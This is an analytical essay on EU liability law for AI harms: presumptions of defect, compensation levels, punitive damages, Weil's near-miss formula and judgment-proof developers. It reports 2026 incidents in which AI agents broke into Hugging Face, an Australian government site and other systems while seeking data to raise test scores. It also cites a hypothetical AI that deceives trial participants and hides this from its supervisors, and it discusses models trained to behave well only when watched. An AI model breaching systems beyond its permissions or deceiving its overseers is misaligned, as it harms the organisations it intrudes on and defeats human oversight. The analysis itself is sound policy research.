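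These rules would help the family in Lyon. An agent that sets a pump ten times too high has obviously malfunctioned, and death is a typical result of an overdose. The blackout victims would have a harder time, because the model did exactly what the criminals asked. They would argue that its safeguards were too weak. Bertolini reports that lawmakers considered extending the defect test from foreseeable use to foreseeable misuse but decided against it.

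Article 10(4) is meant for hard cases like this. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The study criticises these terms as so vague that a generous court and a cautious one could reach opposite results on identical facts. That is a serious problem for an insurer setting a premium, but a smaller one for deterrence. If 90% of valid claims succeeded in half of Europe's courts and 50% in the other half, a developer facing valid claims spread evenly across them would expect to lose 70%, the same as if every court had a 70% success rate.

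The study also warns that defendants may overwhelm claimants with documents. Article 9 partly addresses this, since a court can require the developer to present its evidence in an accessible and understandable form.

With these rules in place, the AILD's withdrawal matters mainly for claims outside the PLD. Frattone argues that the AILD would have been particularly useful when a manufacturer avoids liability under the PLD by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect. This seems doubtful, because a developer that could not have found a defect was rarely careless in missing it. A stronger example is the factory that loses output, because its owner must now prove fault without the AILD's help.

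### The effect on testing and delay

In the example, either testing or delay would reduce the yearly probability of the €5,000 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The developer can lose no more than its €500 billion in assets, so if every valid claim succeeded, either precaution would save it €500 million a year in expected damages. If a valid claim succeeds with probability q, the saving is q × €500 million.

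Suppose the presumptions raised q from 0.5 to 0.7. (These figures are illustrative, since no court ever applied the AILD and the new PLD is only now taking effect.) Either precaution would then be worth €350 million a year to the developer, up from €250 million. Even this large improvement in the claimants' chances would not change what the developer does. With or without the presumptions, it would pay for the testing programme, which costs €100 million, and reject delay, which costs €2 billion.

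The presumptions would change the decision about testing if q started below 0.2, because testing would then save the developer less than €100 million. q could be that low for a claim that depends on records only the developer holds. The presumptions could never make delay worthwhile in this example, because delay would save the developer only €500 million even if claimants were certain to succeed.

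The presumptions could have a much greater effect when testing would have halved the risk. In that case, claimants fall just short of proving that testing would have prevented the catastrophe, so the developer may expect to pay nothing. German courts normally require even stronger proof, enough to convince the judge.

Under Article 4 of the AILD, a 50% chance that testing would have prevented the catastrophe would probably have been enough to make it "reasonably likely" that the failure to test had an influence. The developer would then have had to prove that testing would have made no difference, which it could not do on the same evidence. It would have paid for every catastrophe that followed its failure to test, including the half that testing would not have prevented. Its expected damages would have risen from zero to as much as €1 billion a year (0.2% of €500 billion), ten times the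 cost of testing. This is more than the expected harm caused by its carelessness, counting only harm up to the asset ceiling, but only half the cost of delay.

### Ordinary accidents and catastrophes

One view is that presumptions matter most for small, opaque harms, because someone would investigate a catastrophe anyway. If a faulty update killed four hundred patients in two hundred hospitals, prosecutors and regulators would seize records, and the families could share the cost of experts. A single patient's family would have far fewer resources. The AILD partly reflected this reasoning, since a court would not apply the presumption to a high-risk system if the claimant had reasonable access to sufficient evidence and expertise.

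But using these rules may cost more than a small claim is worth. Bertolini thinks the AILD's disclosure procedure would have been useful "only in high-stake litigation", because it would have required extra court proceedings and expert analysis. Collective actions, which the AILD would have allowed, could have helped when many people suffered the same small harm.

The opposing view is that attribution is hardest in a catastrophe. The criminals behind the blackout might use one company's model to find weaknesses in the grid, a second company's open-weight model to write the code, and an agent built on a third to carry out the attack. If they ran the open-weight model on their own computers, its developer would have no logs of its use. Even a company investigating its own models can be slow to reach an answer, as OpenAI was after the break-in at Hugging Face.

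The presumptions do little to solve this difficulty. Under the AILD, claimants would still have had to prove that the output of a particular defendant's model caused the blackout. Under the PLD, they would have to show that a particular model's defect was at least a likely cause, which is hard if three models fit the evidence equally well. Once they have established a model's role, the PLD helps them more, because the criminals' part in the attack does not reduce the developer's liability and manufacturers responsible for the same damage are jointly and severally liable.

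Bertolini adapts a textbook case to explain why joint liability cannot fill the gap. Two hunters fire at once, one bullet kills a man, and nobody can tell whose it was. Both behaved dangerously, so a court might reasonably hold both liable. Accidents involving AI more often resemble a death that might have been caused by a bullet, a wolf or a falling branch. Joint liability presupposes that each defendant is liable, but some of the suspects may have had nothing to do with the harm.

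The presumptions still matter in large cases that are investigated. After the hospital disaster, an inquiry could establish which update failed, what it did to the pumps and which tests the developer had skipped, but it might not establish whether those tests would have caught the fault. A frontier model's behaviour in tests is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere, so that uncertainty could remain even after a very thorough inquiry. The outcome would then depend on who bears the burden of proof.

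### Parliament's 2025 study

The study appeared in July 2025, after the Commission had announced that it would withdraw the AILD but before it formally did so. Bertolini judged that keeping the AILD unchanged would be even worse than withdrawing it, because claimants would gain little from its complicated procedures and national courts would apply them differently. For high-risk systems, Bertolini thought a clear fault-based rule would be an improvement but preferred strict liability, with one party liable to the victim and then recovering from others in the supply chain.

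Under this proposal, claimants would not have to prove fault or a defect, which would remove most of the argument over what testing would have achieved. The proposal would also drop the development-risk defence, according to Inside Privacy. A defendant could escape liability only in cases of force majeure (an extraordinary outside event) or, possibly, reckless behaviour by the claimant.

The study recommends strict liability mainly to compensate victims at low cost, not to make developers careful. It describes liability's deterrent effect as "hardly observable" beside those of safety regulation and reputation. Its rule covers only high-risk systems, so, like the AILD's disclosure rule, it leaves out the criminals' model and the model that escapes from a laboratory. In a paper for the Future of Life Institute, Fernandez (2023) had instead proposed strict liability for general-purpose systems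 and a reversed burden of proof for other high-risk ones.

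## Why European courts compensate and do not punish

If the family in Lyon proves its case, the court must decide how much the developer owes. The economic argument for liability works only if that sum equals the harm. European courts try to match the award to the loss, but they count fewer losses than an economist would, and the difference can be very large when someone dies.

### Full compensation

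German law requires that compensation be full, not enrich the claimant, and cover only actual losses (Ungerer, *German Law's Dilemma with Punitive Damages*). French law is similar. The court of appeal in Poitiers held that neither the seriousness of the fault nor the defendant's finances may determine the amount of damages, in a case that later went to France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2010).

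A French court would therefore order a developer to pay the same amount whether its engineers forgot to test the agent on pumps or its managers cancelled the tests to meet a launch date. German courts have had a little more freedom since 1955, when the Federal Court of Justice held that damages for pain and suffering should also give the victim some satisfaction. The award may therefore reflect the wrongdoer's degree of fault and financial means. Ungerer thinks the resulting sums are too moderate to compare with American punitive damages.

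European lawyers have several reasons for leaving punishment to criminal and administrative law. Criminal defendants have constitutional protections, such as the rule against punishing someone twice for the same act. Punitive damages, unlike a fine, leave the claimant with more than they lost. And prosecution is a public task, so a private person should not earn a reward for doing it.

These are good reasons as long as some public body does punish. But Germany has no corporate criminal liability. Its authorities can fine a company for its managers' offences, but the general ceiling is €10 million for an intentional offence and €5 million for a negligent one, plus whatever the company gained. These ceilings are very low for a frontier developer. The AI Act allows larger fines, but only for breaches of its own rules.

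### American awards in German, French and Italian courts

The best-known European rulings on punitive damages concern American judgments. A claimant who wins in California may ask a European court to enforce the award against the defendant's assets in Europe. The court can refuse if enforcement would violate public policy, meaning the most basic principles of its own legal system.

In 1992, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to enforce any of the punitive damages in a Californian judgment. The Californian court had ordered a man to pay $750,260 for sexual abuse, including $400,000 in punitive damages. A lower German court had been willing to enforce $55,065 of the punitive part, but the Federal Court enforced only the $350,260 for treatment, placement, and pain and suffering. It objected that punishment was the state's monopoly, that American claimants could take far more from assets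 in Germany than German victims with worse injuries ever could, and that such awards made liability impossible to calculate or insure.

The argument about insurance is the weakest of these. Lutzi (2026) reports in *Dashed hopes and good intentions* that the legal scholar Jan Lüttringhaus has shown that insurers can calculate and cover punitive damages. Deterrence might even be stronger if they couldn't, since a company that cannot pass a risk to an insurer has more reason to reduce it.

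France's Cour de cassation was more open to punitive damages in principle. In 2010 it held that they do not violate public policy in themselves, but do when the amount is disproportionate to the loss and the breach. The case concerned an American couple who had paid $826,009 for a catamaran that its French builder, Fountaine Pajot, had repaired after damage without telling them. A Californian court awarded them about $1.39 million for repairs, $402,000 for legal fees and $1.46 million in punitive damages. The Cour de cassation found the punitive award disproportionate and refused to recognise the judgment. That award was only slightly larger than the one for repairs, so the principle may make little difference in practice. The French scholar François-Xavier Licari called the decision a *trompe-l'œil*, according to Conflict of Laws' *Punitive Damages and French Ordre Public*.

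Italy has moved furthest toward accepting punitive damages. A few years before 2017, its Supreme Court described civil liability as having lost its deterrent and punitive functions, as the reinsurer Gen Re points out. But in judgment 16601/2017, the court's Joint Sections, which settle important points of law, held that American punitive damages are not inherently incompatible with Italian law. *The Italian Supreme Court on the Recognition of Foreign Judgments Awarding Punitive Damages* (Benini, 2026) lists the conditions for enforcing such awards. The foreign law must specify when courts can award punitive damages and set some limit on the amount, and the award must be proportionate to both the compensation and the wrongdoer's conduct.

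The Supreme Court applied this ruling in November 2025 to two Italians who had fraudulently transferred assets out of Californian companies. It allowed enforcement of about $12 million in punitive damages on top of $6 million in compensation, because a Californian statute fixed the total at three times the loss. Benini criticises the court for never properly examining whether the award was proportionate. The requirement that the law limit punitive damages could be a serious obstacle in an AI case, since California's general statute on them sets no maximum.

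Lutzi counts Spain among the more flexible countries and the Netherlands among the stricter ones. These differences matter little to most frontier developers because most of their assets are in the United States, where an American claimant can collect without help from a European court. The differences matter more to a company like France's Mistral.

The rulings also apply only to awards that foreign courts have already made. Even in Italy, the Joint Sections did not give judges a general power to award punitive damages, because the constitution requires a statute for any such payment. A family suing over a death in Milan would still receive only compensation.

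### EU law on punitive damages

EU law does not generally prohibit punitive damages. The Rome II Regulation determines which country's law applies to most cross-border claims for damage. Under its Recital 32, a court may refuse to apply a foreign rule that would lead to punitive damages "of an excessive nature", depending on the circumstances and the court's own legal system.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has mostly let national law decide whether to allow punitive damages. In the 2006 *Manfredi* case, about damages for breaches of competition law, the CJEU held that if a country allows punitive damages in similar domestic cases, it must also allow them for breaches of EU rules. The EU legislature later reversed this for competition claims in Article 3 of the 2014 Antitrust Damages Directive, which bars overcompensation through "punitive, multiple or other types of damages"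 (quoted in Magnus 2025, *Compensation for non-material damage in EU enactments*). Magnus thinks most of Article 3 could apply to other kinds of liability, but no general EU rule extends it to them.

The CJEU case *María Auxiliadora Arjona Camacho v Securitas Seguridad España, SA* (2015) concerned a security guard who lost her job because of sex discrimination. EU law required compensation that was "dissuasive". A court in Córdoba thought €3,000 would compensate her in full, and asked whether it also had to add punitive damages to meet that requirement. The CJEU answered that full compensation was enough. Member states could introduce punitive damages for discrimination, but because Spain had not, its judges could not award them.

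The rulings on data protection are stricter about the amount of damages. In the CJEU's *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025), a bank had sent a message about a job applicant's salary expectations to the wrong person. The German court asked whether the seriousness of the bank's fault could affect the damages for the applicant's distress. The CJEU said it could not, because the right to compensation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no deterrent or punitive function. The regulation uses administrative fines to deter and punish, and these take intention and gravity into account.

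National parliaments or the EU legislature could therefore introduce punitive damages for harm caused by AI. The AILD would not have introduced them, and the PLD requires compensation for non-material losses such as grief only as far as national law allows.

### Where national law goes beyond compensation

Ireland and Cyprus are the main exceptions. Their law of civil wrongs comes from English common law, and their courts can award punitive damages, also called exemplary damages. Irish judges reserve these for outrageous conduct, such as a deliberate violation of someone's rights, and don't award them for ordinary carelessness. The sums are usually modest.

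Victims harmed elsewhere in Europe could not normally get exemplary damages under Irish law by suing in Dublin, where several frontier developers have their European headquarters. For a death in Lyon, for example, an Irish court would normally calculate the damages under French law.

Some countries take away the wrongdoer's profit. When tabloids published invented stories and unauthorised photographs of Princess Caroline of Monaco, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the damages had to counteract the profit motive. She received DM180,000 in 1996, worth about €150,000 today, and later awards to other public figures have reached about €400,000. Ungerer still regards these sums as compensation, because the courts add no separate punitive award. The cases all involve publishers that deliberately exploited someone's identity, and German courts have not extended the approach to companies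 that save money by being careless about safety.

Other laws add a surcharge. A Polish rule allowed copyright owners to claim twice the licence fee without proving their actual loss. EU law permits such a rule, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The CJEU decides that punitive damages are not contrary to Directive 2004/48* (2017), though Poland's Constitutional Court had declared the provision partly unconstitutional in 2015 (IPKat, 2017). A Spanish surcharge is closer to the problem of dangerous technology. If an employer's breach of safety rules causes an accident at work, the employer must pay an extra 30% to 50% of the victim's social security benefits, and the law bars it from insuring against this surcharge.

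France has gone further than a surcharge. Since 2025, Article 1254 of its Civil Code has allowed courts to impose a civil penalty on a business that deliberately breaks its obligations in order to make or save money, and so harms several people in similar situations. The maximum for a company is five times the profit from the breach, and insurance cannot cover it. A developer that deliberately skipped the €100 million testing programme might face a penalty of up to €500 million, if the court treated the saving as profit. However, only the public prosecutor or the government can request the penalty, and the money goes to a fund for group actions. Proving a deliberate breach will also be difficult when developers disagree about which tests are necessary.

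### What a death costs the developer

Governments use the value of a statistical life to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. If each of 100,000 people would pay €33 to remove a one-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay €3.3 million to prevent one expected death. The European Commission's 2019 handbook on the external costs of transport puts the average cost of a road death in the EU at about the same amount, in 2016 prices. Most of that cost comes from estimates of what people would pay to reduce their risk of dying.

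Courts measure the relatives' losses instead. In Germany, close relatives can claim money for their grief, and in 2022 the Federal Court of Justice treated €10,000 each as a guideline from which judges may depart. French courts use an indicative scale of €20,000 to €30,000 for a spouse, €25,000 to €30,000 for a child under 18, and €11,000 to €15,000 for an adult child who has left home. Italian awards are much higher. The Milan court's 2024 tables, which many other Italian courts follow, allow up to about €391,000 for a spouse, parent or child.

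Relatives can also claim the financial support they have lost. If a patient who dies had been contributing €25,000 a year to a spouse and two young children and would have done so for another 20 years, this claim adds €500,000, ignoring discounting. If the patient was retired and had only two adult children who lived elsewhere, the claim may add nothing. The totals below leave out smaller items such as funeral costs.

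| | Patient supporting a spouse and two young children | Retired patient with two adult children |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | About €530,000 | About €20,000 |
| France | About €580,000 | €22,000 to €30,000 |
| Italy | Up to €1.7 million | Less than €780,000 |
| Value in the Commission's handbook | €3.3 million | €3.3 million |

In Germany the developer would pay about 16% of the handbook's value for the first patient and less than 1% for the second. Some economists would use a lower value for an older patient with fewer years to live, but even a tenth of the handbook's value would be sixteen times the German award for the second patient.

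Most of the gap exists because relatives claim for their own losses, while the value of a statistical life mainly reflects what people would pay to stay alive themselves. Few European systems compensate the loss of life itself, so usually nobody can claim for the largest loss. Italy's higher awards also compensate relatives for their own losses, so they are not punitive. Portolano Cavallo's *Punitive damages* describes a 2019 case in which the Supreme Court denied that non-pecuniary damages for the wife and young daughter of a man who died of a work injury were punitive.

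### Deterrence as a side-effect of compensation

Defenders of the European approach can reply that compensation already deters. The CJEU holds that GDPR damages have an exclusively compensatory function, but in *Scalable Capital* (2024), a case about the theft of investors' personal data, it also said that the right to compensation is "likely to discourage" further unlawful conduct. According to the summary of Lutzi (2026), in *Schadensrecht im Wandel*, German law increasingly recognises prevention as a legitimate purpose of damages, although compensation remains the main one.

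A developer has the same financial reason to avoid a €1 million bill whether the judge calls it compensation or punishment. The argument that compensation can deter therefore works well for property damage, where repair costs and lost income are often close to the real loss, but much less well for deaths.

The €800 million in damages assumed earlier for the faulty update that killed four hundred patients comes to €2 million a death, far more than most of the awards in the table. An average of €200,000 would be more realistic in Germany or France and would bring the total to €80 million. The social loss from the deaths is €1.32 billion at the handbook's value.

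Suppose the chance of such an update is 2% a year, and the developer could prevent the disaster by testing each update in a few hospitals first, at a cost of €10 million a year. The tests would be worth about €26 million a year to society. A developer that expected to pay €800 million in damages if the disaster happened would run the tests, because they would reduce its expected damages by €16 million a year. If it expected to pay €80 million, the reduction would be only €1.6 million a year, and damages alone would not persuade it to run them.

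Proving fault would not close this gap. A court could well find the developer careless, since European judges give great weight to human life when they set the standard of care. But the court would still have to calculate damages from the relatives' losses, so a developer thinking only of damages would find it cheaper to be careless and pay. In practice the developer would also worry about losing customers and being prosecuted, and if four hundred patients died, those consequences would probably hurt it more than the damages would.

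The same undervaluation raises the number of deaths it would take to bankrupt a developer. Suppose a developer can pay at most €500 billion, and a disaster causes deaths but no other damage. At €3.3 million per death, damages would reach that limit after about 150,000 deaths. At €200,000 per death, they would not reach it until 2.5 million people had died.

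## Near misses and the missing damages multiplier

Even when a court values the harm correctly, a developer's expected liability is less than the harm it causes if some valid claims fail, or never reach a court because the victim does not realise that an AI system caused the loss. Punitive damages could close this gap by making the developer pay more in the cases that succeed.

### Dividing the harm by the chance of paying

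Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, worked out when a court should charge more, and how much. Suppose a developer that causes a loss L pays damages D with probability q. If the probability of an accident is p(x), the developer expects to pay p(x)qD, while society expects to lose p(x)L. The two sums match when qD = L, so damages should be D = L/q. Compensation accounts for L, and the punitive part is the remainder, L/q − L. (Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham had reasoned similarly about criminal penalties some two centuries earlier.)

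If the loss from the death in Lyon is €3.3 million, the value in the Commission's handbook, and half of valid claims succeed, the damages should be €6.6 million. If the patient was supporting a spouse and two young children, a French court would award about €580,000, so the developer would expect to pay about €290,000, or 9% of the loss.

Under this rule, a developer that is certain to pay owes no punitive damages, however badly it behaved, though Polinsky and Shavell allow a possible exception for people who gain from malicious acts. A merely careless developer that usually escapes liability should pay a large multiple of the harm. Calandrillo (2012) accepts both consequences and would award punitive damages even without egregious conduct. American courts look instead at how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is.

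Polinsky and Shavell also doubt that punitive damages punish companies as intended, since shareholders and customers often bear the cost instead of the culpable employees. This problem matters less for deterrence, because shareholders who expect to bear the cost have a reason to demand more care.

The multiplier works only if the developer can pay the larger sum. If q is 0.5, damages for the €5,000 billion catastrophe should be €10,000 billion, but a developer with €500 billion in assets loses €500 billion with or without the multiplier.

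### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) proposes using punitive damages to get around this limit. The developer would pay in a smaller case for the risk of a catastrophe whose damages could not be collected, while it can still pay and courts still function. The smaller case must involve a near miss, an incident that did little harm but showed that a far larger harm was possible.

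Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected loss is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000 in compensatory damages, a ratio of 200 to 1.

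This arithmetic leaves out the chance that the near miss happens at all. If only one such deployment in ten led to a lawsuit, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. A more general formula, from Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, can correct for this:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

S is the punitive award to one claimant, and N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to pay for. CP is that claimant's compensation, and CT is the total payable harm that the developer's conduct could have been expected to cause.

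The last fraction adjusts for how closely the claimant's injury is related to the catastrophe. EP is an elasticity that equals 1 if precautions that halve the claimant's expected harm also halve the catastrophic risk. EA is the average elasticity across all the payable harms. A maximum dose on a drug pump prevents overdoses but does not stop a model escaping from a laboratory, so a family suing because the pump had no limit would get little or nothing extra. Better isolation of test environments helps prevent both small and large escapes, so the victim of a small escape would get a large extra amount.

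In the running example, N is €10 billion a year (0.2% of €5,000 billion). Suppose the only related near misses are small escapes that each do €5 million of damage, and that one happens with a probability of 2% a year. CT is then €100,000, and the formula gives an award of €500 billion, which is 100,000 times the compensation. If near misses happen with a probability of 10% a year, each has to carry €100 billion, or 20,000 times the compensation. (Both awards should strictly be a tenth smaller, because the developer would also lose its €500 billion in the catastrophe itself.)

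Weil defines CT as expected harm in the formula, but in the explanation that follows tells courts to estimate the harm the system "has actually done". Under the second definition, CT would be €5 million and the award would be only €10 billion, however rare near misses were. The yearly costs at a 2% probability show that this difference is very large for a developer deciding what to spend.

| Rule | Developer pays for a €5 million near miss | Expected cost per year |
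|---|---|---|
| Compensation only, as in most of Europe | €5 million | €100,000 |
| Compensation plus nine times as much | €50 million | €1 million |
| Weil's formula, using actual harm | About €10 billion | About €200 million |
| Weil's formula, using expected harm | About €500 billion | About €10 billion |

Testing or delay would each halve N. If the court used actual harm, either precaution would save the developer €100 million a year, which equals the cost of testing but is far less than the €2 billion cost of delay. If it used expected harm, either would save €5 billion, and the developer would choose delay if no test could help. Neither compensation nor the presumptions in the AILD could give the developer that incentive to delay.

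However, the award of €500 billion equals the developer's total assets. If near misses happened with a probability of only 1% a year, each award would have to be €1,000 billion, and the developer could pay only half. Under the proposal, the developer can therefore be made to pay for the whole risk only if near misses are fairly common, which in this example means a yearly probability of at least 2% (€10 billion divided by €500 billion).

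### The American limit on punitive damages

American law would not allow such awards today either. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle claims over a fatal car accident, and the Utah courts ordered it to pay its own customers $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation. The US Supreme Court struck down the punitive award, saying that few awards would satisfy the Constitution if the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages significantly exceeded single digits. For a near miss with €5 million in compensation, a punitive award of nine times that amount would be €45 million, less than 0.01% of what the formula requires.

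The Court left room for higher ratios when an especially bad act causes little financial loss. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it had upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 of compensation, a ratio of 526 to 1, and the lead opinion took account of the harm that the defendant's scheme could have done had it succeeded. This supports Weil's idea that courts can charge for harm that never happened. But American courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. TXO had acted in bad faith to get better terms on oil and gas rights, whereas a developer whose model escapes has usually been careless at most. Weil acknowledges both this requirement and the ratio limit as obstacles. Calandrillo thinks the ratio limit makes "zero sense" economically, because the right multiple depends on the wrongdoer's chance of escaping liability.

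Weil thinks state courts could drop the malice requirement, but would prefer legislation because developers would then know the rules before the first case. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) still called for changes to the law in October, after a summer of incidents that look very much like near misses.

### The incidents of summer 2026

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model that OpenAI had not yet released, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). According to a later court complaint, about 700 agents took part. They were looking for data that would improve their test scores.

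The known damage was limited. Hugging Face found no tampering with the software it distributes and no bulk copying of databases in the systems it examined (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). But it had to rebuild the affected systems, replace credentials and hire outside forensic specialists (Cameron, *The five-day gap*). For five days it believed that criminals were responsible. OpenAI later disclosed that its models had breached several other services.

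One of OpenAI's agents had already entered an Australian government website during an internal test that asked it for figures on medicines spending. The site published statistics for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the government found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026) reports that the agent got in on 18 June, that OpenAI says it noticed on 11 August, and that the company told the government on 10 September by writing to a general public inbox. When Stone asked, officials could not say what the response had cost in staff time, outside help and postponed work.

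After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, in incidents going back to April. In the most serious case, the model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company identified the incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations three days later. The two organisations it initially reached had not noticed anything.

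### What a European victim could recover

None of these victims has published its losses, so any estimate depends on assumptions. Suppose a French company in Hugging Face's position hires ten specialists for 15 working days at €2,000 a day each, takes 40 of its own staff off other work for ten days at €800 a day each, and spends €200,000 on replacing systems. Its loss would be €820,000, well below the €5 million in the running example.

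The PLD would not help, because companies cannot claim under it. Under French fault law, the company could claim for purely financial losses, so it might recover most of the €820,000, although a court could be reluctant to award wages the company would have paid anyway. A German company might recover much less, because Germany's main fault provision protects interests such as property and health and does not generally cover purely financial loss. If the agent copied data without deleting or altering any, the company might get nothing under that provision.

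People whose personal data the agent took might have a separate claim under the GDPR, if the developer counted as responsible for the processing. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested about €100 in damages for a Facebook user whose only harm was losing control of scraped data. At that rate, claims from 300 people would add €30,000.

Proving fault might be fairly easy. Anthropic says that checking for internet access before the tests and monitoring them in real time could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely. Stone cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI employees had warned of poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face break-in. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances without examining a model's inner workings.

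The expected damages are too small to be a strong deterrent. If such an escape has a 2% chance each year and the victim recovers its full loss, the developer's expected damages are €16,400 a year, which would pay for about eight days of one specialist's time.

No affected organisation appears to have filed a claim for damages anywhere by early December 2026, and there may be no European victim. The European Commission has asked both companies whether the breaches affected any organisation in the EU (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

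Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in California on 29 September over the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LASST is seeking an injunction against unauthorised access but no damages, and that Hugging Face is not a party. LASST says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". LASST's founder hopes an injunction would push the whole industry to change how it develops models, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). It might, but it would not make OpenAI pay for the risk it has already taken.

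### Pricing a catastrophe in court

Under Weil's proposal, a court hearing a claim over one of these incidents would have to estimate how likely the developer's conduct was to cause a catastrophe. Weil suggests using model evaluations. For each route to catastrophe, one set of tests would assess whether the model was capable of it, and another whether a capable model would attempt it. Adding up the expected harms across these routes would give a minimum for N. The estimate should reflect what the developer knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the model.

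The 2026 incidents show how widely experts could disagree. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its instructions had told Claude that there was no internet access. A claimant's expert could answer that one of the models continued the attack after recognising that it had reached a real company. If the first view led a court to a yearly probability of 0.002% and the second to 0.2%, the award for the same €5 million near miss would be €5 billion under the first view and €500 billion under the second.

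Weil has two replies. The first is that every policy on AI risk needs some estimate of the danger, and a court at least makes its estimate after seeing how a particular system failed. This is only partly convincing, because a regulator can often manage with a much rougher estimate. Requiring the €100 million testing programme is worthwhile as long as the yearly chance of catastrophe is at least 0.004%. A regulator could confidently require the tests knowing only that the chance was above this. A court would have to choose a specific figure, and the award would be fifty times larger at 0.2% than at 0.004%.

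The other reply, which Weil gave to Filan, is that juries can make large errors as long as they are not biased in one direction, because developers respond to the average award they expect. That would be right if developers could pay any award. Suppose the correct award is €500 billion, which is also the most the developer can pay, and half of courts award €250 billion while the other half award €750 billion. The average award is correct, but the developer pays only €375 billion on average, so the incentive is too weak even though the errors are unbiased.

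### Fewer warnings

A developer facing a €500 billion bill for a small escape would try very hard to avoid one. Some precautions, such as better isolation, would also make a catastrophe less likely. Others would only remove the warning signs. For example, the developer could train a model to avoid the minor misbehaviour that gets noticed without changing what the model would do with a real opportunity.

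The formula is meant to prevent this. If the developer halves the frequency of near misses without changing the catastrophic risk, CT halves and the award for each remaining near miss doubles, so the developer saves nothing in expected punitive damages. But this protection fails once the award exceeds the developer's assets. When the yearly probability of a near miss falls from 2% to 1%, the award should rise to €1,000 billion, but the developer still pays only €500 billion. Its expected bill falls from €10 billion to €5 billion a year. The developer would therefore gain as much from hiding half the near misses as from halving the risk of catastrophe.

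Weil concedes that the proposal works badly if developers expect near misses to be rare, and suggests compulsory insurance as one remedy, because an insurer may be more cautious than the developer. A model that behaves well in tests but badly afterwards could cause a catastrophe without any near miss first, and Weil's scheme would then never charge its developer anything.

Developers could also stop looking for near misses, or keep quiet about them. Anthropic found its three incidents by searching its own records. If each discovery could cost €500 billion, few companies would start such a search. Polinsky and Shavell's rule has a similar problem, because its multiplier is largest for wrongs that would probably have stayed hidden. Economists usually suggest charging less to those who report themselves, which would restore some of the incentive to search. Stone wants the law to require disclosure,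 since developers hold almost all the evidence about what their agents did.

### Who should receive the money

The French company that lost €820,000 would become one of the richest in Europe if it kept a €500 billion award. The prospect of such an award would give every organisation with a suspicious entry in its security logs a reason to sue, however weak its case.

Deterrence depends on what the developer pays, so the victim need not receive all of it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, considers legislation that would divert part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. The claimant must keep enough to make the case worth bringing, but a very small share would be enough, since 0.01% of a €500 billion award is €50 million. France's civil penalty already goes to a fund, but the penalty is set without regard to the catastrophe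 that might have happened.

As another solution, the American law professor Catherine Sharkey proposed in *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (2003) that part of what American courts call punitive damages should instead go to funds that compensate people the defendant harmed who are not in court. Compensation fits the European idea of damages better than punishment does. If an agent entered twenty companies' systems and only one sued, societal damages could cover the losses of the other nineteen, which is close to what Polinsky and Shavell's multiplier achieves. They would not cover a catastrophe that never happened, because it has no victims to compensate.

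The money offered or requested after the 2026 incidents was mostly meant for shared defences. OpenAI apologised to Australia and promised to fund better cyber defences and a local response task force, according to *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (The Straits Times, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for full records of what its agents had done and for $100 million of computing power for developers and researchers to build security tools. The $100 million is more than a hundred times the loss estimated above for a French company, and it would mostly benefit people other than Hugging Face. But no court had ordered OpenAI to provide it, and *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in late July that OpenAI had agreed to neither request.

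## Losses larger than the developer can pay

A court can order a developer to pay any sum, but victims can collect only what the developer and its insurers have. A defendant is judgment-proof if it cannot pay everything it owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell analysed how this limit changes a firm's behaviour.

### How the ceiling weakens the incentive

A strictly liable firm that could pay for any loss L would choose the level of care x that minimises x + p(x)L, where p(x) is the probability of the loss. If L exceeds the firm's assets, A, the most it can lose is A, so it minimises x + p(x)A and stops adding care when −p′(x)A = 1.

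In the running example, A is €500 billion and L is €5,000 billion, so the ceiling cuts the yearly value of each precaution to the developer from €5 billion to €500 million. The developer therefore pays for the €100 million testing programme but refuses the €2 billion delay. Testing is worth its cost to the developer only if the ceiling is at least €100 billion, and delay only if it is at least €2,000 billion.

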